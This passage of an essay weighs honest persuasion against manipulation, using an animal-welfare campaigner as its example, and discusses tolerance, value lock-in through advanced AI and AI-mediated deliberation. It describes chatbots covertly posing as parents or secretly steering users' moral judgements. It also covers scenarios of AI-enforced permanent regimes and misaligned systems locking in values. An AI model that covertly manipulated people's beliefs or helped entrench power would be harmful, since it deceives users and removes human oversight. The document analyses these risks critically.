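In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano offers a rule for people who judge actions by their results. They should weigh the consequences of an action as if choosing it made everyone know they are the kind of person who would do it. Before inventing a statistic, a campaigner would have to suppose that the public had always known she invents statistics when it suits her, in which case nobody would have believed her real ones. The rule isn't absolute, and Christiano would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would give away a secret.

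A critic replied to him that people judge honesty by ordinary standards, regardless of the private rule a person follows. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) adds that we trust a person who abhors lying more than one who only fears being known as a liar. An advocate who is honest because it is useful will struggle to convince anyone that she would stay honest if it stopped being useful.

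### Tolerating the intolerant

Some rivals want to end the debate as well as win it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, the intolerant will eventually destroy its tolerance. He still thought it most unwise to suppress intolerant views while argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote him in support of censorship. He claimed a right to use force against movements that forbid their followers to listen to argument and teach them to answer it with fists or pistols.

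Rawls took a similar position in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, but that others may restrict its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security or free institutions are in danger. Otherwise they should leave the sect alone, and its members may come to value the freedom they live under.

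The German lawyer Karl Loewenstein, who had emigrated to America after the Nazis came to power, was more willing to act. In 1937 he described fascism as a technique for winning power by stirring up emotion. Fascists used free speech and elections to gain the power to abolish both, so he wanted a "militant democracy" that would ban private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties, even if that meant compromising some of its own principles. West Germany banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to ban another far-right party, the NPD. The court found that the party wanted to overthrow the democratic order but had no realistic prospect of doing so. This reasoning is close to Rawls's test.

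None of these arguments would justify the campaigner in silencing the egg producers, who lie about eggs but haven't tried to stop her from answering. Loewenstein's argument would be especially easy for her to abuse, because anyone can describe an opponent's emotional appeal as a threat to democracy.

She could still ask for a law against chatbots that pose as parents. Alexander's *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016) argues that harsh treatment is more tolerable when a society agrees on it in advance and applies it consistently. People can find out what a libel law forbids, but they can't find out in advance what they mustn't say if anyone who takes offence can gather some friends and beat them up. Agreed sanctions should also be rarer, because one angry person isn't enough to impose them. Alexander treats prior agreement and consistency as a minimum, since many legal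 sanctions have been unjust.

He says he would be frightened if skinheads were beating up Jews like him, but not if they were circulating a petition to expel Jews, because hardly anyone would sign. He admits that he is safe only as long as the skinheads fail to persuade a majority. A rival who manipulated people very effectively could win that majority and then use the agreed procedure to pass whatever law he liked.

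### Can deliberation be kept apart from competition?

Christiano later considered the same problem on a much larger scale. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want and settle their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition favours whichever views are best at winning, and it pushes people to rely on the first AI system available. He would like two people, Alice and Bob, to be able to compete without the contest changing what they end up valuing.

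Alice and Bob could stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt even economic development that might give one of them an edge. Christiano prefers to "decouple" competing from thinking. Each of them would have a trustworthy AI system that made money for them and kept them safe while they took their time to reflect. Later they would tell the systems how to use what the systems had gained.

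Christiano acknowledges that the plan runs into trouble when Alice and Bob talk to each other. They need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't, and because the best case for a view often comes from someone who takes it seriously. But when they talk, each can leave out awkward facts or play on the other's fears. If Alice expects Bob to get better at manipulating her, she has a reason to become smarter before he does, perhaps by relying on an AI system she doesn't trust. Bob has the same reason, so both rush the thinking they wanted to do slowly.

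Christiano suggests that rivals could agree early on not to race or manipulate. The best time is before either knows which will be more powerful, because afterwards the stronger one will have less reason to accept limits. But if competition moves quickly and negotiations slowly, they may not agree in time. They would also need a definition of manipulation that a referee could apply. The computer engineer Wei Dai, whose comments inspired much of Christiano's thinking on this, complains that almost nobody is working on such agreements.

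Alice and Bob could instead deliberate apart. Juries deliberate away from the lawyers for a few days, but Christiano thinks people might need to stay apart for a very long time. Alice and Bob would lose the chance to learn from each other, and when they met again, neither could be sure the other hadn't decided to treat them as an enemy.

An AI system that shields its owner from manipulation would let her stay in touch with other people, but it has to keep up with systems that serve less scrupulous owners or nobody at all. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes the assumption this depends on, that whatever strategy an AI system with alien goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a comparable one. Wei Dai doubts this, arguing that a system that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that simply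 pursues its goals well, especially if rivals exploit those mistakes. Christiano answers that the owner can tell the system to gain resources and keep them under her control, without choosing the strategy herself.

If the shield blocks every message that might manipulate Alice, it will probably also block some arguments she ought to hear. If she chooses the settings, she may screen out whatever makes her uncomfortable. A less ambitious shield could label claims, check sources and point out omissions while letting every message through. That would help more against false statistics than against manipulation by a companion she is afraid of losing.

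Wei Dai also suggests that people may reason as well as they do only because competition forced them to. Enlightenment habits of argument spread partly by conquest and partly because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothes do. Christiano partly agrees. He finds it a little scary that a community with hopeless standards could keep its resources forever if nobody could outcompete it, but he sees little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning.

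The two disagree about how much is at stake. Wei Dai thinks failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder failures. He thinks competition would prevent perhaps half of the first loss but mostly wouldn't prevent the second. Neither had data to support these figures.

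In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Ian Shapiro argues that deliberation undermines the competition between political programmes that keeps a democracy healthy. He also argues that people with strong preferences and plenty of money can easily hijack institutions meant to encourage deliberation.

Competition corrects some mistakes. An army with false beliefs about artillery will lose to one with true beliefs. But competition is a poor safeguard against moral errors whose victims have no power. Hens can't fight back, so an army won't lose because it has false beliefs about them.

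### Between surrender and imitation

The campaigner can do several things about the chatbots without copying their tactics. One is to expose them, which suits hidden manipulation because the parents' stories lose most of their force once shoppers know a trade association paid for them. But someone has to trace the accounts first, and the firm can replace them within hours.

Correcting false claims helps people who already believe them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, corrections undid all the damage under nearly ideal conditions. If they worked as well here but reached only half the shoppers the firm had misled, they would reduce the manipulation's effect from 0.15 to 0.075 a year. The correct view would then fall from 50 to 44 per cent in ten years, instead of to 27 per cent.

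Warnings can reach people before manipulation does. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that short YouTube advertisements about common tricks made viewers about five percentage points better at recognising them. If warnings cut the remaining 0.075 by a third, the campaigner would hold her ground. But a warning can also make people distrust everyone. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news, and found that players mostly became more suspicious of all news, including true stories. It is safer to warn shoppers about a specific trick, such as chatbots posing as parents, than to tell them to trust nobody.

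Enforceable rules can reduce manipulation at its source, though often very late. In 2006 an American judge found that the big tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades, and ordered them to publish corrections. Appeals delayed the first corrections until 2017. By then the share of American adults who smoked had fallen to 14 per cent, from about 42 per cent in 1965. Taxes and smoking bans explain part of the decline, but anti-smoking campaigners had made much progress against a dishonest and much richer opponent without having to invent evidence.

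The campaigner can also make some of her restraint depend on her rival's. In 2016 Christiano was willing to retaliate against people who wronged him because they expected to get away with it. Six years later he was mostly unwilling, unless they had accepted the penalty beforehand, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. The campaigner and the producers could each leave £1 million with a referee. If either side used fake identities or invented evidence, the referee would give its deposit to the other. If the producers refused this arrangement, she could publicly ask them why.

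In the manipulation game, retaliation hurts only the player who cheated, but if the campaigner answers the producers' lies with her own, she also deceives shoppers, who haven't cheated anyone. She can retaliate without involving shoppers by pulling out of joint projects with the producers, ending any private talks with them, or asking supermarkets to drop them as suppliers until the chatbots stop.

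## Whether persuasion is fast enough before lock-in

Honest methods tend to be slow, which is acceptable to the campaigner if the debate stays open. But if some group makes its own values permanent first, a better argument made later will have no effect on them.

### How values could become permanent

Rulers have often tried to fix a society's values permanently, and some have eliminated a rival view. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. But a society's values can still change when rulers die, their heirs want different things, or foreign armies invade. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.

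He draws on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Under their definition, values are locked in when powerful actors might once have adopted many different values, but now hold only a few of them and are very unlikely to adopt any others. For example, indifference to the suffering of hens could be locked in among the powerful even if society kept changing in other ways.

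Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, puts it in charge of robot police and soldiers, and stores copies in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. Because AI systems may change as they learn, the government also periodically reloads the original to check that the systems in use still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle what the American constitution means.

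Earlier rulers needed soldiers who were willing to obey them, but a regime with AI supporters doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could ensure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of humans.

Death would also stop being a reliable source of change. Generational replacement is slow, but it has been one of the main ways societies abandon old values. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even mortal rulers could choose the values of the next generation, since most new minds would probably be AI systems that somebody had designed. A ruler's subjects might sincerely approve of the regime because it had made them that way. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for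 example, could make himself unable to doubt.

Foreign rivals could still upset these plans, unless one country gets so far ahead that it has no rivals. A stable balance of power could also keep rivals from upsetting them. For example, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely.

A group wouldn't need all this technology at the start. If it can secure its power for ten years, it can use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that any of it will happen, but he expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

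### Reasons to doubt it

The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, replies that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values change a great deal. Software can in principle last forever, but it decays and people keep rewriting it. He also sees no reason why immortal beings couldn't keep competing with one another, and he doubts that any one AI system or organisation will pull far enough ahead to take over the world.

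In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky concedes that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his case for this century's importance. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive. But it might not keep values open in a useful way, because it could fill the galaxy with whichever beings work hardest and fight best. He also points out that an open society can close at any time and may then never reopen. A society with a 1 per cent chance of closing permanently in each decade would have a 63 per cent chance of closing within 1,000 years.

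MacAskill's reading of history is also disputable. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compared society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) treats this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious.

The plan for an eternal constitution depends on engineers being able to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend and check that it still has them, and nobody can yet do either reliably. If they fail, a powerful system with the wrong goals might still lock in values that no human chose. Whether a regime could last a billion years matters little to the campaigner, because one that lasted 500 years would already defeat her.

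### Five years or twenty-five

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for expecting it soon, tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the testing organisation METR estimated that the leading model succeeds half the time on tasks of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tests are unreliable above that length. If the doubling rate continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, before the end of 2028.

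Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the median forecast for when was 2050. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events, gave 2047. These dates are later partly because the panel uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

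Even after advanced AI arrives, lock-in could take decades or never happen, because somebody would still have to gain enough power, trust an AI system to enforce their values, and want to lock them in. But the decisive step could also come before AGI, if a group gains so much power by ordinary political means that others can no longer stop it. Five and 25 years are therefore only examples of a short and a long deadline.

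Suppose 10 per cent of people hold the correct view and the campaigner wants half to hold it. In the conversion model, the log-odds have to rise by ln 9, or about 2.2. Her view needs a conversion advantage of about 0.44 a year to get there in five years, or about 0.09 a year to get there in 25. On the same scale, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose by roughly 0.07 a year, and early Christianity, in Stark's account, grew by roughly 0.03 a year.

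| Share who hold the view now | Advantage needed to reach half in 5 years | Advantage needed to reach half in 25 years | Time to reach half at 0.07 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.76 | 0.55 | 197 years |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.18 | 66 years |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.09 | 31 years |
| 27% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 14 years |

A view that starts at 10 per cent and spreads as fast as support for same-sex marriage did would reach 14 per cent in five years and 39 per cent in 25. At the rate early Christianity spread, it would reach 11 and 19 per cent. Both movements were unusually successful, so most advocates should expect to do worse. To reach a majority in 25 years, the view would have to spread about a quarter faster than support for same-sex marriage, which was one of the fastest changes in moral opinion on record. To do so in five years, it would have to spread six times as fast.

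### Persuading fewer people

If a small group will make the decision, she needs to persuade a majority of that group, not half the population. Suppose 200 executives, officials and researchers will decide which values the most powerful AI systems have, and 20 of them already agree with her. She could spend ten hours with each of the other 180 in a working year, and she would need to win over only 81 of them for a majority.

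Her rivals can meet with the same people, however, and may have better connections. People who work together also tend to share assumptions, so the 200 may all be wrong about the same thing. Everyone else would then live under values they had no chance to examine or reject. For the billions who weren't part of the discussion, the result would be closer to seizure than to persuasion, even if she used only honest arguments on the 200.

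The values that developers choose could also shape what those billions come to believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people and AI systems that adapt to one another. In its model, users can converge on a consensus that suits most or all of their subgroups badly. When developers add fixed values, these pull everyone towards the centre, even if people hardly influence each other directly. This is a mathematical result that nobody has observed in a real population. But it resembles the case of the walkers whom a 1 per cent pull kept within a few metres of a fixed point, and that pull would work just as well if the point were in the wrong place.

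The campaigner could more fairly ask the 200 to build systems that describe rival moral views accurately, accept correction, and refuse to help anyone cancel elections. Both a developer who disagrees with her about hens and the farmer can agree to all of this.

### Can AI speed up moral discussion?

If AI gave people six times as many useful conversations about hens and nothing else changed, an advantage of 0.07 would rise to 0.42, nearly enough for the five-year deadline. Chatbots can change moral judgements quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, using a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed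 to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them.

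The study is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that this drift doesn't explain the effect, but having the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle would have been a better test. If the effect is real, the chatbot can make people either stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, so it would speed up moral change without making the change more likely to be an improvement.

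Other researchers have used AI to help people deliberate with one another. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) tested it with 5,734 people. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the winning drafts. Members vote, write criticisms, and vote again on revised versions.

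According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that the groups were less divided afterwards. The AI initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, then gave the minority extra weight after receiving participants' criticisms. It produced a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed minutes, and a round took about 15 minutes.

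These experiments used AI from 2023, and current models could probably mediate better. But the machine was designed to find common ground, which Tessler and colleagues define as what people will accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Its designers deliberately left out any check on whether the opinions were well informed. If everyone in a group shares a prejudice about chickens, a good mediator will express it clearly and fairly. The philosopher Volpe, cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, objects that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with what Habermas meant by deliberation.

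Tessler and colleagues suggest a way to include many more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. In theory, ten such stages would be enough for everyone on Earth. Nobody has shown that this works, and it could put new ideas at a disadvantage. If one person in 100 holds the correct view, only about one table in ten will have anyone to speak for it, and the view would then have to survive every later summary.

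AI speeds up the mediator far more than the participants. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Some would rather not take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If the sceptics stay away, the others' agreement will leave out their objections.

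Two recent projects use AI to disagree with people. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), groups discussing moral questions with a contrarian AI teammate appealed to care for others somewhat more often than groups without one, although most messages contained no moral language. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues describe CONSIDER, a prototype that argues against the user's view to help her understand her own values better. They took the idea from Mill. They don't count a move towards the middle as a success, and note that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered or may just be tired. They have not yet reported a trial.

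AI can make it easier to find a good opponent or a fair summary, but none of this work shows that people reach correct values any faster, let alone six times faster.

### Buying time

An advocate who can't speed up persuasion could try to delay lock-in. If slower AI development moved lock-in from five years away to 15, a view that starts with 10 per cent support and gains 0.07 in log-odds a year would reach 24 per cent by then instead of 14. Delay helps her only if her view is gaining support, and it would help a false view that was gaining support just as much. It may also be hard to arrange. *How to make the future better* warns that many of the steps MacAskill recommends carry risks of their own, such as making an international arms race worse.

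Institutions could also make decisions easier to reverse. A treaty that divides up space or gives an AI system powers of enforcement could expire unless people renew it. If a rule comes up for renewal every ten years and has an 80 per cent chance of passing each time, it has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving a century of votes. Good rules would lapse as well, so the ban on slavery should not have an expiry date. An expiry date also offers little protection if the people who benefit from the rule control the vote.

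The most ambitious proposal is the "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thought in 2022 that this would be worth spending many centuries on. More recently, he has treated it as one possible form of "viatopia", a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and many futures remain possible.

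Somebody would have to stop countries from racing ahead while everyone else deliberated. Hanson objects that any power strong enough to do this could itself freeze the world's values, and he thinks MacAskill ignores the danger. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. MacAskill does recognise a related difficulty he calls the lock-in paradox, that people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Hanson's objection seems serious to me. It counts most against a single world authority and less against several powers that agree to limits and can check on one another, though such an agreement would be easier to break.

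Waiting also lets existing harms continue. At the present rate, humans would slaughter over seven trillion chickens during a century of reflection. But a society could postpone only irreversible decisions and ban factory farms in the meantime, as long as later generations were free to repeal the ban.

### What to argue for first

On these numbers, an advocate with 10 per cent support and perhaps five years before lock-in should argue first for keeping the question open. She is unlikely to win the debate about hens in that time, but she can get help keeping it open from people who reject nearly everything else she believes. If ten groups with incompatible values are equally likely to be the one that controls a lock-in, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing for good, which gives it a reason to prevent lock-in even if its moral views are wrong.

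The group that expects to win will be hardest to persuade to leave the future open. It may even feel a duty to lock in its own values, since otherwise fascists might take over one day. MacAskill observes that fascists could reason in the same way about liberals and communists. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes him as saying that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for open-minded values over narrow ones, but that removing the risk altogether would be better still.

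She could campaign for limits on how long anyone may control the most powerful AI systems, for humans to have the power to repeal any law that machines enforce, and against permanent claims to resources in space. She would also have to protect the freedom to criticise all of these arrangements. Karnofsky allows that locking in some things, such as human rights, might be good, and an open debate needs a few firm rules to stay open. A permanent ban on cages does not belong among those rules, however much she may want one, because the debate can continue without it and egg producers could equally claim the right to lock in a conclusion they are sure of.

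## Committing to deliberation that may change one's own values

If the campaigner asks egg producers to leave the question of cages open, they can fairly ask whether it is open for her too. Her position is like that of Sally, the psychiatrist in Scott Alexander's parable in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. Sally and her patient each think the other is ill, so they agree to both take the same drug. The one who recovers is the patient half the time and Sally the other half.

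The bargain works only if the drug cures whoever is ill. If it just made people agreeable, the healthy one might adopt the other's delusion. Sally can't tell from her own confidence which of them needs the drug, since a deluded patient would feel equally sure of being the psychiatrist.

An advocate who enters a discussion with her conclusions fixed is like someone who tries to cure a man with a pill while hiding her own under her tongue. If she is the patient, she will stay ill, and if he notices, he has no reason to swallow his. The advocate is only preaching, and she can't expect other people to put their views at risk in return. Alexander compares public argument to a classroom where everyone believes they are the teacher. They compete for the blackboard and set homework that nobody does, and one of them responds to terrible test results by proposing a more engaging curriculum.

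People who deliberate honestly risk being persuaded themselves. When Alexander published his case against Donald Trump, some readers replied with the case for him, and two people who had been leaning towards Hillary Clinton said they felt uncomfortably close to being convinced.

### Listening, acting and being bound

An advocate might promise only to listen, which means letting what she hears change how sure she is. She might also promise to act on whatever view she then holds. A much stronger promise is to be bound by the group's result, even if it doesn't convince her.

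Suppose the campaigner must choose whether to demand an outdoor system (A) or a better kind of barn (B), and is 70 per cent sure that A is better. She can put the question to a group that will deliberate for a weekend. Groups like this choose the better option 80 per cent of the time, whether that is A or B, and their mistakes are independent of hers.

The chance that A is better and the group favours it is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The chance that B is better but the group favours A is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the group favours A, she should be 0.56/0.62, or about 90 per cent, sure of A. If it favours B, she should be 0.14/0.38, or about 37 per cent, sure of A, and should switch to B. If she follows the group in both cases, she chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time.

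If the group is right only 60 per cent of the time, she should end up 78 per cent sure of A when it agrees with her and 61 per cent sure when it doesn't. She would demand A in both cases, so listening doesn't change her choice. Being bound by the group would lower her chance of choosing correctly from 70 to 60 per cent.

| What she does | Group is right 80% of the time | Group is right 60% of the time |
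|---|---|---|
| Listens but demands A regardless | 70% | 70% |
| Acts on her revised view | 80% | 70% |
| Follows the group's result | 80% | 60% |

On these figures she never gains by being bound, provided she knows how reliable she is. But suppose she feels 90 per cent sure of A, and people who feel this sure about such questions are right only 60 per cent of the time. If a group that is right 80 per cent of the time favours B, she will calculate that A still has a 69 per cent chance of being better, and ignore the group. She will then be right 60 per cent of the time, rather than the 80 per cent she could have achieved by binding herself.

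Whether this commitment is wise depends on the group, however. A British abolitionist in 1780 would have been foolish to commit to accepting the conclusions of a dozen countrymen who had never questioned the slave trade, though he could still have learned from them what its defenders would say.

Even a group that is right only slightly more often than chance provides some evidence. If a campaigner starts out 70 per cent sure of A, and three groups that are each right 60 per cent of the time independently favour B, the campaigner should then be only 41 per cent sure of A. Alexander says he has never changed his mind in a single moment, but was moved part of the way by each of a series of things.

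She can also use the arithmetic to check whether she is really listening. Before meeting the group that is right 80 per cent of the time, she has a 62 per cent chance of ending up 90 per cent sure of A, and a 38 per cent chance of ending up 37 per cent sure. Weighted by their chances, these average to the 70 per cent she started with. If she expects to become surer when the group agrees with her and to stay just as sure when it doesn't, she has decided in advance to discount the evidence against her.

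### The pill Gandhi refuses

The calculation assumes that she wants to choose correctly. If she only wants cages to disappear, she has a reason to avoid any discussion that might make her stop wanting that.

Gandhi would refuse the pill that made him want to kill people because he can foresee that some of them would die. Knowing that he would feel fine about it afterwards doesn't reassure him. The campaigner can likewise foresee that if a weekend of deliberation made her indifferent to cages, the hens would lose an advocate.

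Alexander describes a more gradual version in which Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder. He might accept, thinking of the good he could do with the money. But each pill would make him less reluctant to take the next. Deliberation also tends to change people in small steps. The campaigner may approve of each step when she reaches it and still end up with values that would horrify her today.

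Gandhi can examine an argument for killing and reject it partway through. He can't do that with a pill that would make him want to kill, and the pill would work even if killing were wrong. But if he cares only that nobody is killed, a sound argument for killing would be as unwelcome to him as the pill.

### Why obey a reflected self?

Antirealists who define correct values as the ones they would hold after ideal reflection seem to have a simple answer to Gandhi. They can say that the campaigner should welcome reflection because her reflected self is the authority on what she should value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks why that self should have any authority over her, although he had long been inclined to accept this kind of definition.

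Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, Galaxy Joe, with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny machines that are computing something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through whatever process produced Galaxy Joe. But he would also agree with his brainwashers if they did their job well, so his future agreement can't show that the process was good.

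Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would convert her too. Afterward she would say that it had opened her eyes, but for now it looks to her like brainwashing. If there are no moral truths to check against, it is hard to say which description is right. He considers treating an influence as suspect if it would have worked whatever it was promoting, as a hypnotic pattern might. But people also grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that brainwashing.

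An antirealist has trouble saying which process of reflection is the right one. Knowing all the facts wouldn't be enough, because she would still have to choose between conflicting desires. If she picks the process she prefers today, she treats that preference as infallible, though it could be as mistaken as any of her others. If she picks the process she would prefer after reflecting, her reasoning is circular, and a brainwashed person could approve of brainwashing on the same grounds. Carlsmith concludes that the selves we could become through reflection are only possible advisers, and that we have to decide how far to trust each one.

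This is a good reason not to promise obedience to some distant version of oneself, but a much weaker reason to avoid a weekend with the farmer. On Sunday evening the campaigner can still explain her new view in words she would have understood on Friday, and her friends can question her about it. Carlsmith says he would put a lot of trust in a version of himself who could see all of space and time but was not much cleverer than he is. His trust fades as the advisers he imagines become harder to understand.

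People would also welcome some changes in advance. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred is devoted to making his puppy happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. In another, Betty passionately supports a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend. Both would change their minds if they knew the truth. The campaigner could be making Alfred's mistake if hens feel less than she thinks, or Betty's if she joined the movement to fit in. She has a reason to find out, even if she would refuse Gandhi's pill.

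### Wanting what is good, whatever it proves to be

A second reply to the Gandhi example is that the campaigner may want the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever is in fact best. She should still refuse a pill that changes her values, because it would change them whether or not the new ones were better. But she should welcome a good argument against her present aims, since it would help her get what she wants. This reply doesn't depend on the authority of a reflected self.

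A campaigner against hen cages may want cages gone for its own sake, or she may want what is best and think that means getting rid of cages. She would hand out the same leaflets either way, and she may not know which motive is hers. She could ask herself how she would feel if scientists proved that hens feel nothing. If she wants what is best, she should be relieved that billions of animals had not suffered. If she is disappointed, she may have become attached to the campaign itself.

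This motive may be rare. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of such reflection confusing or senseless, assume it would leave their views unchanged, or see their reflected selves as unpleasantly alien. Others might reflect only within limits, refusing to question their religion or their environmentalism, for example. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite no survey evidence, but their suspicion seems plausible, because people say they want to know whether they are wrong much more often than they look for someone who might show them.

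Deliberation can begin without this motive. Sally's patient took the drug to cure her, not to discover which of them was ill. Likewise, a farmer who only wants to keep his barns may agree to a fair discussion because he is 70 per cent sure it will prove him right, and the campaigner may agree because she is just as sure it will prove her right. Their chances can't add up to 140 per cent, so at least one of them is overconfident, but both will take part. The difficulty comes when one of them loses the argument and has to decide how to respond.

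### What deliberation does to people

The political scientist James Fishkin uses deliberative polls to test what happens in discussions like these. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together to discuss the subject in good conditions, and survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes one such poll, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Another 844 voters answered the same questions but did not join the discussions.

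Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 of the proposals, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party at its own end of the scale. According to Stanford News (2021), they moved closer together on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these changes were statistically significant. The voters who stayed at home hardly changed their views.

| Proposal | Democrats' average rating | Republicans' average rating |
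|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, then 2.4 | 7.1, then 4.7 |
| Continue protecting people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.7, then 9.3 | 4.6, then 6.1 |
| Require cars, trucks and buses to have zero carbon emissions | 6.9, then 6.1 | 3.3, then 3.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, then 7.9 | 3.5, then 3.0 |

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democrats also became more opposed to this, so the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further. On vehicle emissions, nearly all the change came from Democrats. The parties came no closer on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy. Like Sally, a voter arriving on Thursday could not easily have guessed which of her views would change by Sunday.

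Even Republicans with the strongest views, who had rated the cut in refugees at 10, gave it an average of 6.5 afterwards. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because a person who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so the shift among Republicans as a whole is better evidence.

However, the changes may have had little to do with values. A voter could change her mind about refugees because she learned how the government screens them, while caring about safety as much as before. Two parties can also move closer together without both becoming more accurate, since one of them may have been right to begin with.

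In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Discussion made the liberals more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives more conservative.

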